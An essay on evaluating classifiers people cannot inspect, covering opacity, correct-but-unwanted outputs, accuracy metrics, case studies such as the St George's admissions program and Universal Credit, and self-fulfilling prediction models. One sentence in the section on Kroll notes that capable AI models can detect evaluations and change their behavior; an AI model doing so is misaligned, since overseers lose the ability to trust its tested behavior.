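# Assessing Classifiers That People Cannot Inspect

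## What makes a classifier uninspectable, and how a correct output can be unwanted

A classifier assigns each input to a category, or gives it a score that decides the category. The input may be a loan application, a CT scan, an email or a benefit claim. Banks, hospitals, courts and welfare offices use classifiers, and some of these have an inner logic that people cannot follow, sometimes including the people who built them. Anyone assessing such a classifier cannot check its logic directly and needs other evidence that it does what it is meant to do.

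The simplest classifier to picture is a ruleset, a set of explicit if-then rules such as "if the applicant earns less than $1,500 a month and rents her home, approve." People usually write the rules, though a learning program can also produce them. A learned classifier is built from examples. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes the usual procedure, in which a learning algorithm uses a large collection of inputs paired with outputs to produce a model that predicts outputs for new inputs. The developers then add a decision rule, often a threshold, so that a spam filter discards every email whose predicted probability of being spam is above a cutoff. Large language models are now used for this kind of work too, and Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, count those that write assessments or recommendations as decision-making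 systems.

Both sorts of classifier have a specification, which is what the builders set the system to do. The rules define it in a ruleset, and the labels do so in a learned classifier. Labels are the outputs that the developers attached to the training examples and set the algorithm to predict.

### Why people cannot follow some classifiers

A classifier is uninspectable when people cannot in practice follow the path from its input to its output. Much of the writing on this goes back to Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), which traces opacity to secrecy, lack of expertise, and the way learning algorithms work at scale. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) summarizes this division.

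Secrecy is the least technical cause of opacity. A company or state agency deliberately withholds a classifier's workings, and disclosing them would remove the opacity. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes two forms of secrecy. People may not know that a scoring system exists, or they may know that it exists but not how it works. One example of a secret system is COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that any reviewer with statistical training could assess COMPAS's reasoning if the vendor gave access.

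Disclosing a classifier's code does little for people who lack the expertise to read it. A defendant or caseworker who receives ten thousand lines of code needs an expert to interpret them. This kind of opacity depends on who is looking. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that a system may be understandable in principle and still be opaque in practice to the person who has to use it.

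Size and form are harder to deal with, because here the owner may publish everything and the expert may still fail. Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that they defy practical inspection. Their test is whether a person can simulate the model in her head, turning inputs into outputs as the model would. Four mathematical properties bear on this:

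- In a linear model the output changes at a steady rate as an input changes, so a reader can extrapolate.
- In a monotonic model the output only ever moves in one direction as an input rises.
- In a continuous model a small change of input never produces a sudden jump.
- Dimensionality is the number of variables. Nobody can picture more than three at once, and each new variable adds interactions to keep in mind.

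Large learned models tend to do badly on all of these. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) says they contain potentially billions, and in some cases trillions, of weighted relations, with unexpected jumps and reversals.

Selbst and Barocas then add a property that people often confuse with inscrutability. They call a model nonintuitive when it makes no intuitive sense, even if it is simple enough to follow. In an example they borrow from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, a marketer picks the shoes to advertise to someone by the fruit that person eats for breakfast. Anyone can understand that rule, but nobody can sensibly explain why it holds, so nobody can tell from reading it whether it is a sound basis for a decision. The distinction matters for assessment because explanation methods (procedures that produce a simplified account of why a classifier gave an output)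 address only inscrutability. Even a perfect one would give the reader only the fruit rule. To judge that rule, she would need to know how the developers arrived at the model, which data they used and what they tried and dropped.

Søgaard (2023), cited in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), draws a related distinction. We may not know why a network gives a certain output for a certain input, or why training on a given dataset produced the network's parameters. Answering the first question does not answer the second.

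### Readable rules that nobody can check

It is tempting to conclude that rulesets are safe and learned models are not. A small invented case shows the trouble with that. Suppose a town creates a payment for people who lose wages because they look after a sick relative at home. The office opens a jobseeker file for every applicant and works by four rules:

1. Anyone who gives 35 or more hours of care a week counts as a full-time carer.
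2. Full-time carers need not look for work, so the office closes their jobseeker files.
3. The office takes an applicant's lost wages from the open jobseeker file. If there is no open file, it records lost wages of zero.
4. The office pays anyone whose recorded lost wages exceed $200 a month, and refuses everyone else.

Each rule has a decent reason behind it. The second spares carers pointless interviews, and the third keeps out losses that nobody has checked. Amira gives her father 40 hours of care a week and has lost $900 a month in wages. The office closes her file because she counts as a full-time carer. It then records her losses as zero because the file is closed, and refuses her because her losses are zero. Her neighbor gives 20 hours, has lost $300 and gets the money. If Amira cut her care to 34 hours, the office would pay her too. Her refusal results from the rules in combination,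 not from any one of them. The ruleset is also discontinuous, since one extra hour of care at the full-time threshold reduces a payment to zero.

A patient reader can find this among four rules in a few minutes. But 20 yes/no inputs already give 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible cases. A reviewer who spent one minute on each, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need almost nine years. Checking combinations of rules is no easier, because Amira's refusal depends on four rules acting together, and a ruleset of 100 rules contains 3,921,225 different sets of four. A computer could quickly check a million cases against a stated principle, such as that more care should never turn a payment into a refusal, but somebody would have to think of the principle first.

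Lipton, writing about machine learning, reaches the same conclusion. He counts a model as transparent in the strict sense if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. By that standard, an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network (a learned classifier that passes its input through layers of simple arithmetic). He also notes that a very large decision tree can still have a short path for any one case. Amira's refusal is likewise easy to trace once she has received it, but her case is hard to find among the million before she applies.

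### Errors, and results that are correct but unwanted

An error is an output that breaks the specification. If a programmer had typed $2,000 instead of $200 in the fourth rule, the office would have refused the neighbor in error, and testing the software against the written rules would have caught the mistake. Amira's refusal would pass that test. It is a correct but unwanted result because it follows the specification but goes against the town's purpose. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, similarly distinguishes a system's fidelity to its specification from whether the specification meets the design goals and fits the real world. Fixing an error requires changing the program, while fixing an unwanted result requires changing the specification or how people use the output.

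A correct but unwanted result can come about in five ways.

- A rule applies where its purpose fails. The office's third rule exists to keep out unproven losses, and it wipes out Amira's although she has the payslips to prove them.
- A classifier accurately predicts a proxy label, which is a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. A model that predicts health costs will correctly give a low score to a very ill man who cannot get to a doctor, though the clinic wanted to find the people in most need of care.
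- A classifier reaches the right answer by a shortcut, a feature that goes with the right answer in the available data but is not what the task is about. Lipton imagines a dataset in which the only orange objects are basketballs, so that an image classifier can label every orange thing a basketball and score well even on pictures kept back for testing.
- An accurate prediction prompts a harmful action. A pneumonia model gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death, presumably because hospitals had treated them more aggressively, and a triage desk that relied on it might have treated them less.
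- A classifier draws a true inference that nobody wanted it to draw. Software that an employer bought to plan holiday cover works out from a woman's calendar that she is having cancer treatment, and shows this to her manager.

The five problems partly overlap, and one system can have several at once. In every case, checking the outputs against the specification reveals no error.

### What three common measures register

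Much of the evidence on classifiers is numerical, and the most common measures are AUC, calibration and the demographic parity gap. For example, a lender might run a new classifier on the old applications of thirty people who all received loans. The classifier scores each borrower by the predicted probability of repayment and approves anyone who scores above 0.5.

| Group | Score | Borrowers | Repaid | Output |
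|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 10 | 8 | approve |
| A | 0.2 | 5 | 1 | refuse |
| B | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | approve |
| B | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | refuse |

AUC, also written AUROC, is the chance that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Here 15 borrowers repaid and 15 did not, so there are 225 pairs with one borrower from each group. The borrower who repaid has the higher score in 144 pairs and the same score in 72, so the AUC is (144 + 36) / 225 = 0.80.

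A classifier is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. Exactly 80 percent of the borrowers with a score of 0.8 repaid, as did 20 percent of those with a score of 0.2. This holds in each group separately, so the classifier is perfectly calibrated on these data.

The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups in the share of people who receive the positive output. The classifier approves 10 of 15 people in group A and 5 of 15 in group B, a gap of 33 percentage points.

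These measures can change independently. Halving every score, to 0.4 and 0.1, leaves the AUC at 0.80 because the ranking has not changed, but the scores are no longer calibrated. The parity gap falls to zero because the classifier now refuses everybody. None of these measures depends on whether repayment was the right thing to predict, so they would all stay the same even if the lender cared more about whether a loan left the borrower better off. Lipton writes that accuracy and AUC offer little assurance that automated decisions will be acceptable.

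### Whether inscrutability is a choice

Kroll objects to describing software systems as black boxes. He argues that people build every system for a purpose and that somebody decides it is fit for that purpose. That person must have had reasons, and outsiders can demand them. Outsiders can also study a system through its design (its goals, requirements and rejected alternatives) and its measured inputs, outputs and outcomes, without following each step of the computation. Kroll calls it malpractice by the system's controller when an organization trains a model on whatever data it has and then cannot account for the results. He also rejects complexity as an excuse, since aviation relies on complex systems with robust safety guarantees.

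In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (2026), Cofone recounts the case of nH Predict, a tool that a UnitedHealth subsidiary used to forecast how long elderly patients would need care after an illness or operation. The company fought for years to limit what it had to disclose, until a federal court in Minnesota ordered it in March 2026 to produce internal documents. According to the lawsuit, roughly nine in ten appeals against the tool's denials succeeded, and fewer than one patient in 500 appealed. Patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so the first figure is not the error rate for all denials, but it was reason enough to investigate. The company could have published both figures without revealing any code. Cofone and Strandburg add that decision-makers control how opaque a system is through the type of model they choose, and that the more explainable model often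 performs only slightly worse, though they concede that the loss varies from case to case.

So a claim that a system is too complex to scrutinize deserves suspicion, especially when it comes from the owner. But the objection proves less than the title of Kroll's paper suggests. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) distinguishes "shallow" opacity, which is due to power structures, from "standard" opacity, which is due to how the system processes information. Kroll's argument is strong against shallow opacity, but for standard opacity it mostly establishes who is to blame. Even if the owner is at fault for choosing an inscrutable model, the model remains inscrutable to both the owner and any later inspector. Kroll grants that learning technologies are generally difficult to understand at the level of mechanism, and that audits can never guarantee a full account of how a system works.

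*Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (Strandburg, 2019) shows that two practical problems remain even when the owner of an inscrutable model cooperates. It is harder to tell whether the model's criteria will carry over to unusual cases or new situations. Data scientists and subject experts also have more trouble discussing the model, and the subject experts are the people most likely to notice that a criterion makes no sense. The most capable recent AI models can also detect an evaluation and change their behavior, and Rost holds that even full access to their weights (the numbers set during training) and training logs does not solve that problem.

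How much Kroll's remedy helps therefore depends on where the fault lies. The design documents record a decision to predict cost instead of need, and a reviewer who asks for them will find it. But for the classifier that relied on the color orange to recognize basketballs, the documents would accurately record that the developers trained it to recognize basketballs and that it did well on the test pictures, while the reliance on color would exist only in the model's parameters.

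## Case reports of systems that worked as built and did harm

Researchers built the pneumonia model that gave patients with asthma a low risk of death in the 1990s, and they caught the problem before any hospital relied on it. Three other systems went into use before their problems were caught: an admissions program at a London medical school, the monthly income calculation in a British benefit, and a formula for home-care hours in Arkansas. All three mostly did what their owners had specified, and they harmed people until somebody took a complaint to a regulator or a court.

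### Pneumonia triage

The project tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit. The models had to predict each patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. This would save money and be safer for the low-risk patients, since hospitals are dangerous for anyone with a weak immune system.

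*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict patients' risk of dying from pneumonia. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the results. On a second dataset the networks led by only about 0.02. The project also tried a program that learns if-then rules, which was less accurate than the networks but produced rules people could read. One of the rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

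The rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia is medically backwards, but it was true of the patients in the data. People with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The specification was to predict deaths among patients who had received the usual care, and the rule did so correctly. But triage staff need to know the risk a patient would run if the hospital sent her home, which is much higher than average for patients with asthma.

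The researchers noticed the pattern only because the rule learner had produced it as a readable rule. They were sure the networks had learned it too. They could have corrected the networks for asthma, for example by removing it from the inputs or by retraining without the patients who had it, but they could not find out which other similar patterns the networks contained. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home. The project therefore went ahead with logistic regression. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

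Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset, which covers 14,199 patients, 10.86 percent of whom died. They trained a model that is more flexible than logistic regression but that people can still read. It computes a risk score as a sum:

score = b + Σ f<sub>j</sub>(x<sub>j</sub>) + Σ f<sub>jk</sub>(x<sub>j</sub>, x<sub>k</sub>)

Here b is a baseline, each f<sub>j</sub> is a curve showing how one feature changes the risk, and each f<sub>jk</sub> does the same for a pair of features. The score is the logarithm of the odds of death. For example, being 85 or older adds about 0.35 to the score, which multiplies the odds by about 1.4. The full model (GA2M in the table) has 56 terms, 46 for single features and ten for pairs, and a doctor can view each one as a graph. The version without pairs is called GAM. The team also trained both versions to predict which patients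 would return to the hospital within 30 days of leaving.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

Random forests and LogitBoost combine many decision trees and are hard to read. On the pneumonia data, the readable model beat both and came close to the old networks' performance. But Caruana and colleagues used the dataset on which the networks had led by 0.02. We don't know whether a readable model could also have closed the 0.09 gap on the other dataset.

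In the new model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, like asthma, appeared to lower the risk of death. The 1990s project had missed these two additional patterns. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, that such patients get earlier and more aggressive care, and wanted to investigate before changing anything. None of the 46 features records treatment, so they could not test this with the data. The heart-rate graph was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the dataset contained no patient in that range. Apparently the people who compiled the records had entered every normal heart rate as zero.

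An expert can easily repair such a model by deleting a term, or by redrawing its curve so that asthma raises the risk. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not raise or lower the predictions overall. Retraining the model without the asthma feature is less safe. Caruana and colleagues warn that the remaining curves then change because features are correlated, and wheezing, another of the 46 features, might take over part of the asthma pattern. The usual test cannot confirm a repair, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients and a corrected model would probably score slightly worse on them.

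The readmission model was also hard to read because of its size. It has more than 4,000 terms, and the team looked at the six most important terms for each of three patients rather than trying to go through the whole model.

### The St George's admissions program

St George's Hospital Medical School in London had about twelve applicants for each of its 150 places. A member of staff, Dr. Franglen, wrote a program to choose which applicants to interview. *A blot on the profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), describes its history. Franglen wanted to save the selectors work and hoped to remove inconsistencies in how they chose. He based the program on a careful analysis of their past decisions and adjusted it until, by 1979, its scores had a 90 to 95 percent correlation with the selectors' gradings. By 1982 the computer did all the initial selection.

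The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. It then gave women and members of racial minorities a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record. Lowry and Macpherson estimated that up to 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race.

The program met its specification. Franglen had built it to reproduce the panel's choices, and the panel had discriminated. Lowry and Macpherson point out that the program added no new bias. The panel's gradings were a proxy label for merit, and a correlation of 90 to 95 percent showed that the program had copied the proxy well. That figure would have reassured anyone who trusted the panel. The consistency Franglen hoped for may even have hurt some applicants, because when panel members disagree, an applicant at least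 has a chance of being graded by a fairer member.

In December 1986 two senior lecturers at the school, Dr. Burke and Dr. Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced the Race Relations Act. Many of the staff did not know what the program contained, but not because the mathematics was difficult. Those who did know had failed to report the bias.

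The makeup of the school's student body would not have revealed the bias either. Twelve percent of the students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5 percent at Westminster Medical School. Lowry and Macpherson note that such a percentage means little without the corresponding percentage among applicants, and nobody could obtain that while the form did not ask about race. Calculating a demographic parity gap requires the same information about applicants.

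The Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination but decided not to serve it with a formal notice. A minister's answer in the UK Parliament's *St George's Medical School* confirms that the school accepted the findings and revised its admissions procedures. The school also offered places to three people it had turned down. Looking beyond the one school, the Commission recommended that staff who take part in selection find out what a program contains, that no single person control any stage, and that the national application form ask about racial origin so that somebody could monitor the results.

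### The monthly income calculation in Universal Credit

Universal Credit is a British benefit for people on low incomes, both in and out of work. The Department for Work and Pensions designed it so that a computer could calculate millions of awards a month without an official's judgment. The Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) concerns four of its rules:

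1. A claimant's assessment periods last a month and start on the day of the month on which she first claimed.
2. Her earnings for a period are the wages she actually received in it, as her employer reported them to the tax authority.
3. A claimant with children may keep a fixed part of her earnings, the work allowance. In 2018 this was £192 a month for someone who also received help with housing costs.
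4. The computer takes 63 percent of any earnings above the allowance off her maximum award.

Danielle Johnson, who worked as a school dinner lady and had a young daughter, earned £472 a month. Her maximum award was about £950. She had claimed on August 31, 2017, so her assessment periods ran from the last day of one month to the next-to-last day of the following month. The school paid her on the last working day. Whenever a month ended on a weekend or a holiday, her wages arrived a day or more early and fell into the same assessment period as the previous month's wages. Applying the four rules to her figures gives these awards:

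| Wages in the period | Earnings above £192 | Deduction | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | £0 | £950.00 |
| One | £280 | £176.40 | £773.60 |
| Two | £752 | £473.76 | £476.24 |

Johnson's actual awards were over £900, about £750 and about £480. These swings do not cancel out, because a month with no wages has nothing to set the work allowance against. Two ordinary months bring in £1,547.20 of benefit, while a month with no wages and a month with double wages bring in £1,426.24. The difference of £120.96 is 63 percent of one work allowance. In 2018 a worker with Johnson's dates had four months with no wages, and so lost about £484. Johnson told the court that she had lost £500 over a year.

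Johnson brought her case alongside three other working mothers. One of them, Claire Woods, received £64 in one month and well over £1,000 in others. Universal Credit was meant to encourage people to work, but Woods turned down a promotion because two payments of the higher wage in one period would have wiped out her award. She later took a secretarial job with a livestock auctioneer who was willing to pay her at a safer time of the month.

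Two courts disagreed about whether the computer had made an error. In January 2019 the Divisional Court held that it had, because the regulation required a calculation "based on" the amounts received, which the judges thought left room to adjust when a month's wages arrived early. The Court of Appeal rejected that reading in June 2020. Lady Justice Rose concluded, with some reluctance, that the department had understood the regulation correctly, since the drafters had meant a computer to apply it without working out which wages belonged to which month.

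The awards were correct, but the judge agreed that the outcome was "odd in the extreme" and ruled that the department was acting irrationally, and so unlawfully, by refusing to make an exception. The department's own barrister accepted that the effect on the four women was arbitrary and served no policy. Meers, in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, likewise calls the effect an arbitrary consequence of the computer system's design.

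Some of the trouble came from the pay dates that employers reported. The tax authority's guidance tells employers who pay early because of a holiday to report the normal pay date. According to the claimants, following this guidance would have prevented the problem for people whose contracts named the last day of the month, though perhaps not for those whose contracts named the last working day.

At a workshop in January 2012, officials planning the system estimated that weekends and holidays would shift 30 million benefit payments a year. But the court found no evidence that anyone had warned the minister about the same thing happening to wages. The problem came to light when claimants saw its effect on their bank accounts and sued.

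The department argued that changing the program would cost at least £7.35 million, and that correcting cases by hand instead would take an official an hour and a half each time. Rose did not accept that the program could not be adjusted. The dates of weekends and holidays are known years ahead, so the computer could recognize two similar wage payments in one period and move the second to another.

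The department then adopted a similar remedy. In October 2020 it introduced legislation that lets it move a reported wage payment to another assessment period, according to the UK Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*. The UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Written Question* (2020) records that an MP asked about compensation for money already lost and was told that the legislation would reallocate earnings "in future." At least one claimant appealed successfully. In the Upper Tribunal's *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2023), a judge set aside four awards from 2020 as unlawful and told the department to decide them again.

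The number of people who lost money is uncertain. The Court of Appeal mentioned a possible 85,000 claimants, while the department told the UK Parliament that the judgment affected "a small minority." Both could be true, because the benefit was meant for 6.5 million households.

### Care hours in Arkansas

For about 17 years, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgment to set how many hours of home care severely disabled people received under Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. They commonly allowed up to 56 hours a week. In January 2016 the state replaced this with a method called Resource Utilization Groups. According to the legal research service Midpage (2017), the method sorted each person into a tier based on an assessment, each tier carried a fixed number of hours, and the nurse could no longer change that number.

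The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* explains that the federal government had approved the state's new care program on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. State officials also said the old system invited favoritism, though *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) reports that recipients saw no evidence of this.

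Many people lost a large share of their care. One was Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and was looked after by his parents. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020) records that the state had been paying for 56 hours of care a week. He and the other claimants in the state case alleged an average cut of 43 percent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). They described going without food, lying in soiled clothing and missing treatment.

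The claimants and the state dispute how many people were in this position. In *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, the claimants' lawyers estimate that about 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the program faced cuts. The state maintained that a substantial percentage had gained hours, but the claimants replied that the state could not produce the data. Kevin De Liban, who led the litigation, told Axios that the state had never projected how large the cuts would be (*States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, 2026).

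Not all of this was the ruleset working as built. A press report in the AI Incident Database, based on De Liban's account, mixes three different problems:

- The calculation left out some conditions, including cerebral palsy and diabetes. If the method called for them and the software ignored them, this was a coding error. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Past Contest Entries* (2018), which describes flaws that "erroneously" cut people's hours, supports that reading.
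- Assessors entered wrong answers. One recorded that a man with two amputated limbs had no mobility problem, because he could get around in a wheelchair.
- A single point, for a fever in the past three days or an open pressure sore, could greatly change a person's hours for the whole year. This follows from the design, since any system of fixed tiers has edges where a small difference moves someone up or down.

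Only the last of these gives a correct but unwanted result. The best-known claimants are Ledgerwood and Tammy Dobbs, whose story opens Lecher's article. Both have cerebral palsy, so a coding error may explain part of what happened to them, and neither is a clear example of a ruleset that did harm by working properly. Such errors can be numerous, as in Colorado, where Lecher reports that coders put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system in the mid-2000s.

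People found out about the Arkansas method when their hours fell, and only lawsuits exposed the flaws in the calculation. Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who designed the system, agreed that most people could not easily understand it but did not think this mattered. "My washing machine isn't simple," he told Lecher. He said officials ignored his advice to phase in the changes and let staff adjust the results. In Idaho, which had built its own formula for care budgets, people who heard appeals said they lacked the expertise to question the formula's results, so an appeal was of little use.

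The courts stopped the Arkansas method because of how the state had introduced it. In 2016, a federal judge ruled that the state had given recipients inadequate notice (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts*, 2016). In January 2017, seven people sued in state court, alleging that the department had hidden the algorithm from public input (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Seven Individuals with Disabilities Continue the Legal Fight*, 2017).

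A judge blocked any cuts to the seven claimants' hours, and the state supreme court upheld his order that November. In May 2018 the judge barred the state from using the method for anyone until it adopted the method properly. These rulings establish that the state did not give the public proper notice. The claimants' lawyers also claimed that the formula was irrational, but no court needed to decide that.

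The method was hard to get rid of. The department responded with an emergency rule to bring it back without public notice, and the judge suspended the rule and found the department in contempt (Associated Press, 2018). The state could not easily return to the nurses either. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*, a federal official wrote that the government would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion."

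The legislature eventually told the state to drop the system. Its successor was technically simpler, but the lawyers report in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that it classified 30 percent of the people on the program as ineligible for any care, and that many lost their care before they could appeal. Other states use their own formulas, and Osman, Paul and Weil compare five of them in *Calculated Need*.

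### What a case report is evidence of

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a mechanism exists. Anyone with the regulations and a calendar can recompute Danielle Johnson's awards. The evidence for the explanation of the asthma rule is weaker. The explanation fits what the hospitals did, but testing it directly would mean withholding intensive care from some patients with asthma, which no doctor could ethically do.

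Case reports also record how people discovered a problem, and accuracy checks did not reveal the problem in any of these four cases. Usually somebody had something to compare the output with. The researchers could compare the asthma rule with medical knowledge, Johnson could compare one month's payment with the next, and Ledgerwood knew how many hours a nurse had given him. A person who first applied for care in Arkansas in 2016 had no earlier figure, and a rejected applicant to St George's saw only a rejection. People with no such comparison are less likely to complain. The rarity of appeals against nH Predict suggests that even people who know what they have lost often do not contest it.

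The known cases are therefore a poor sample, probably with too many sudden cuts and rules that somebody could eventually read. Three of these four systems were rulesets, but that isn't evidence that neural networks are safer. In the pneumonia project, researchers found a pattern by reading the rules, and the networks had almost certainly learned it too. If the researchers had trained only networks, they might have had no case to report.

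Some of the reports give the number of people one system harmed, such as 60 applicants in 2,000 or 4,000 recipients in 8,000. These figures can't be used to estimate how many systems do harm, which would require a survey that starts from a list of institutions instead of a list of complaints. The Independent later reported a survey of this kind, in which applicants with non-European surnames were significantly less likely to win a place at 12 of 28 medical schools. The survey measured discrimination in admissions whether a person or a program selected the applicants.

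These cases also don't establish that people would have decided better. The St George's program copied human selectors, and the Arkansas formula replaced nurses whose fairness was disputed. The formula gave many recipients a lower figure than a nurse did, but determining which figure was more accurate would require an independent measure of how much care each person needed.

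## Proofs that an accurate classifier can still do harm

A proof shows what must happen with any classifier that meets its stated assumptions, so unlike a case report, it can cover classifiers that have never drawn a complaint. It establishes that a kind of harm is possible and under what conditions, but not how often those conditions hold in real hospitals, courts and banks. Researchers have proved several such results about classifiers that pass the usual accuracy checks, and these results all hold whether or not people can read the model.

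### Predictions that come true because people act on them

Doctors often use a prediction of how a patient will fare to decide whom to treat. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), by van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, shows that acting on the prediction can make it look more accurate while patients get worse. In a hypothetical example, a hospital offers radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumor grows. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so they get lower scores and lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is withholding it from the patients it would help most.

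In the paper, a model is self-fulfilling if its AUC is at least as high after deployment as before, and harmful if some group of patients has worse expected outcomes under the new policy than under the old one.

A hypothetical example shows how a model can be accurate and still do harm. Suppose a hospital has 500 patients with fast-growing tumors and 500 with slow-growing ones. When it treats everyone, 40 percent of patients with fast-growing tumors and 70 percent of those with slow-growing tumors survive six months. The hospital then treats only patients with slow-growing tumors, and six-month survival among those with fast-growing tumors falls to 20 percent.

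| Policy | Survivors, fast tumors | Survivors, slow tumors | All survivors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everybody | 200 | 350 | 550 | 0.65 |
| Treat slow tumors only | 100 | 350 | 450 | 0.75 |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues derive in an appendix to their 2023 preprint that, when a model gives only two scores, its AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the higher score and the share of the dead who had the lower score. Before the new policy, these shares are 350/550 and 300/450, which average 0.65. Under the new policy, they are 350/450 and 400/550, which average 0.75. The model's scores are unchanged, but they separate survivors from the dead more cleanly because another 100 people died, all of whom had the lower score.

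The general result covers a deliberately simple setting, with one treatment, one yes/no outcome, and one yes/no feature that doctors used to ignore. Before the model arrived, they treated everybody or nobody. Now they treat only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold, which separates the two groups. The mix of patients does not change. Only one group's treatment can then have changed, so the AUC rises when that group's outcomes move further away from the other group's. This may be good or bad news, depending on what the model predicts and whom doctors treated before:

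| What the model predicts | Who gets treatment now | Who got it before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome, such as survival | Patients with the best prospects | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |
| A good outcome, such as survival | Patients with the best prospects | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| A bad outcome, such as a heart attack | Patients at high risk | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
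| A bad outcome, such as a heart attack | Patients at high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |

The tumor example belongs in the top row. The bottom row describes many prevention programs, where a falling AUC is a good result. Suppose that without a preventive drug, 500 people have a 30 percent risk of a heart attack and another 500 have a 10 percent risk. Doctors then give the drug to the high-risk group, which halves that group's rate to 15 percent. This prevents 75 heart attacks but lowers the model's AUC from 0.66 to 0.56, so a hospital that withdrew any model whose AUC fell would withdraw this one.

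A high AUC before deployment does not protect patients from a harmful model. If the treatment never lowers any group's chance of survival, then reserving it for patients with good prospects cannot lower the AUC, however well or badly the model predicted beforehand. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also simulated a range of treatment effects. Harmful self-fulfilling models occurred even when the treatment effects were not extreme, and sometimes the AUC rose by more than 0.1. This makes such models plausible, but the researchers chose the range of values, so the simulations do not show how often they occur in real hospitals.

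The pneumonia model falls outside this setting because hospitals already treated patients with asthma differently. Its failure would also have been easier to see. If doctors had sent patients with asthma home, the extra deaths would have occurred among people with a low predicted risk, so the AUC would probably have fallen. In the tumor example, the extra deaths occur among the patients the model predicted would die.

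### What calibration adds

A hospital might hope to catch the problem by also checking calibration. The tumor model is no longer calibrated, because it predicted 40 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, which was right when it was built, but now only 20 percent survive.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this has to happen whenever a model makes a difference. For each group,

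change in outcome rate = change in treatment × effect of treatment

where the change in treatment is 1 if the group gains it and −1 if the group loses it. For fast tumors this is −1 × 0.20, a fall of 20 percentage points. A model that was calibrated before deployment stays calibrated only if the product is zero for every group. Either no group's treatment changed, or it changed only where the treatment has no effect on the outcome.

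The paper concludes that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. This is a little too strong, because the theorem covers only the outcome the model predicts. In the paper's example, radiotherapy does not help patients with slow-growing tumors. A policy that stopped giving it to them would spare them the side effects without changing survival or calibration.

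Broken calibration is also an ambiguous warning. The heart-attack model loses its calibration too, since it predicted 30 percent and the rate is now 15 percent. The direction of the gap distinguishes the two cases only if nothing else has changed. For example, survival with fast tumors could also have dropped because other hospitals began to refer sicker patients.

Updating the model may make things worse, though many guidelines recommend that hospitals do so when a model's performance drifts. If this hospital retrains the model on its new records, it will predict 20 percent survival for fast tumors and 70 percent for slow ones. The model will be perfectly calibrated, with an AUC of 0.75, but its predictions will still favor the policy that leads to 100 additional deaths in every 1,000 patients. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, the monitoring plans of American and European medicines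 regulators also focus mostly on predictive performance.

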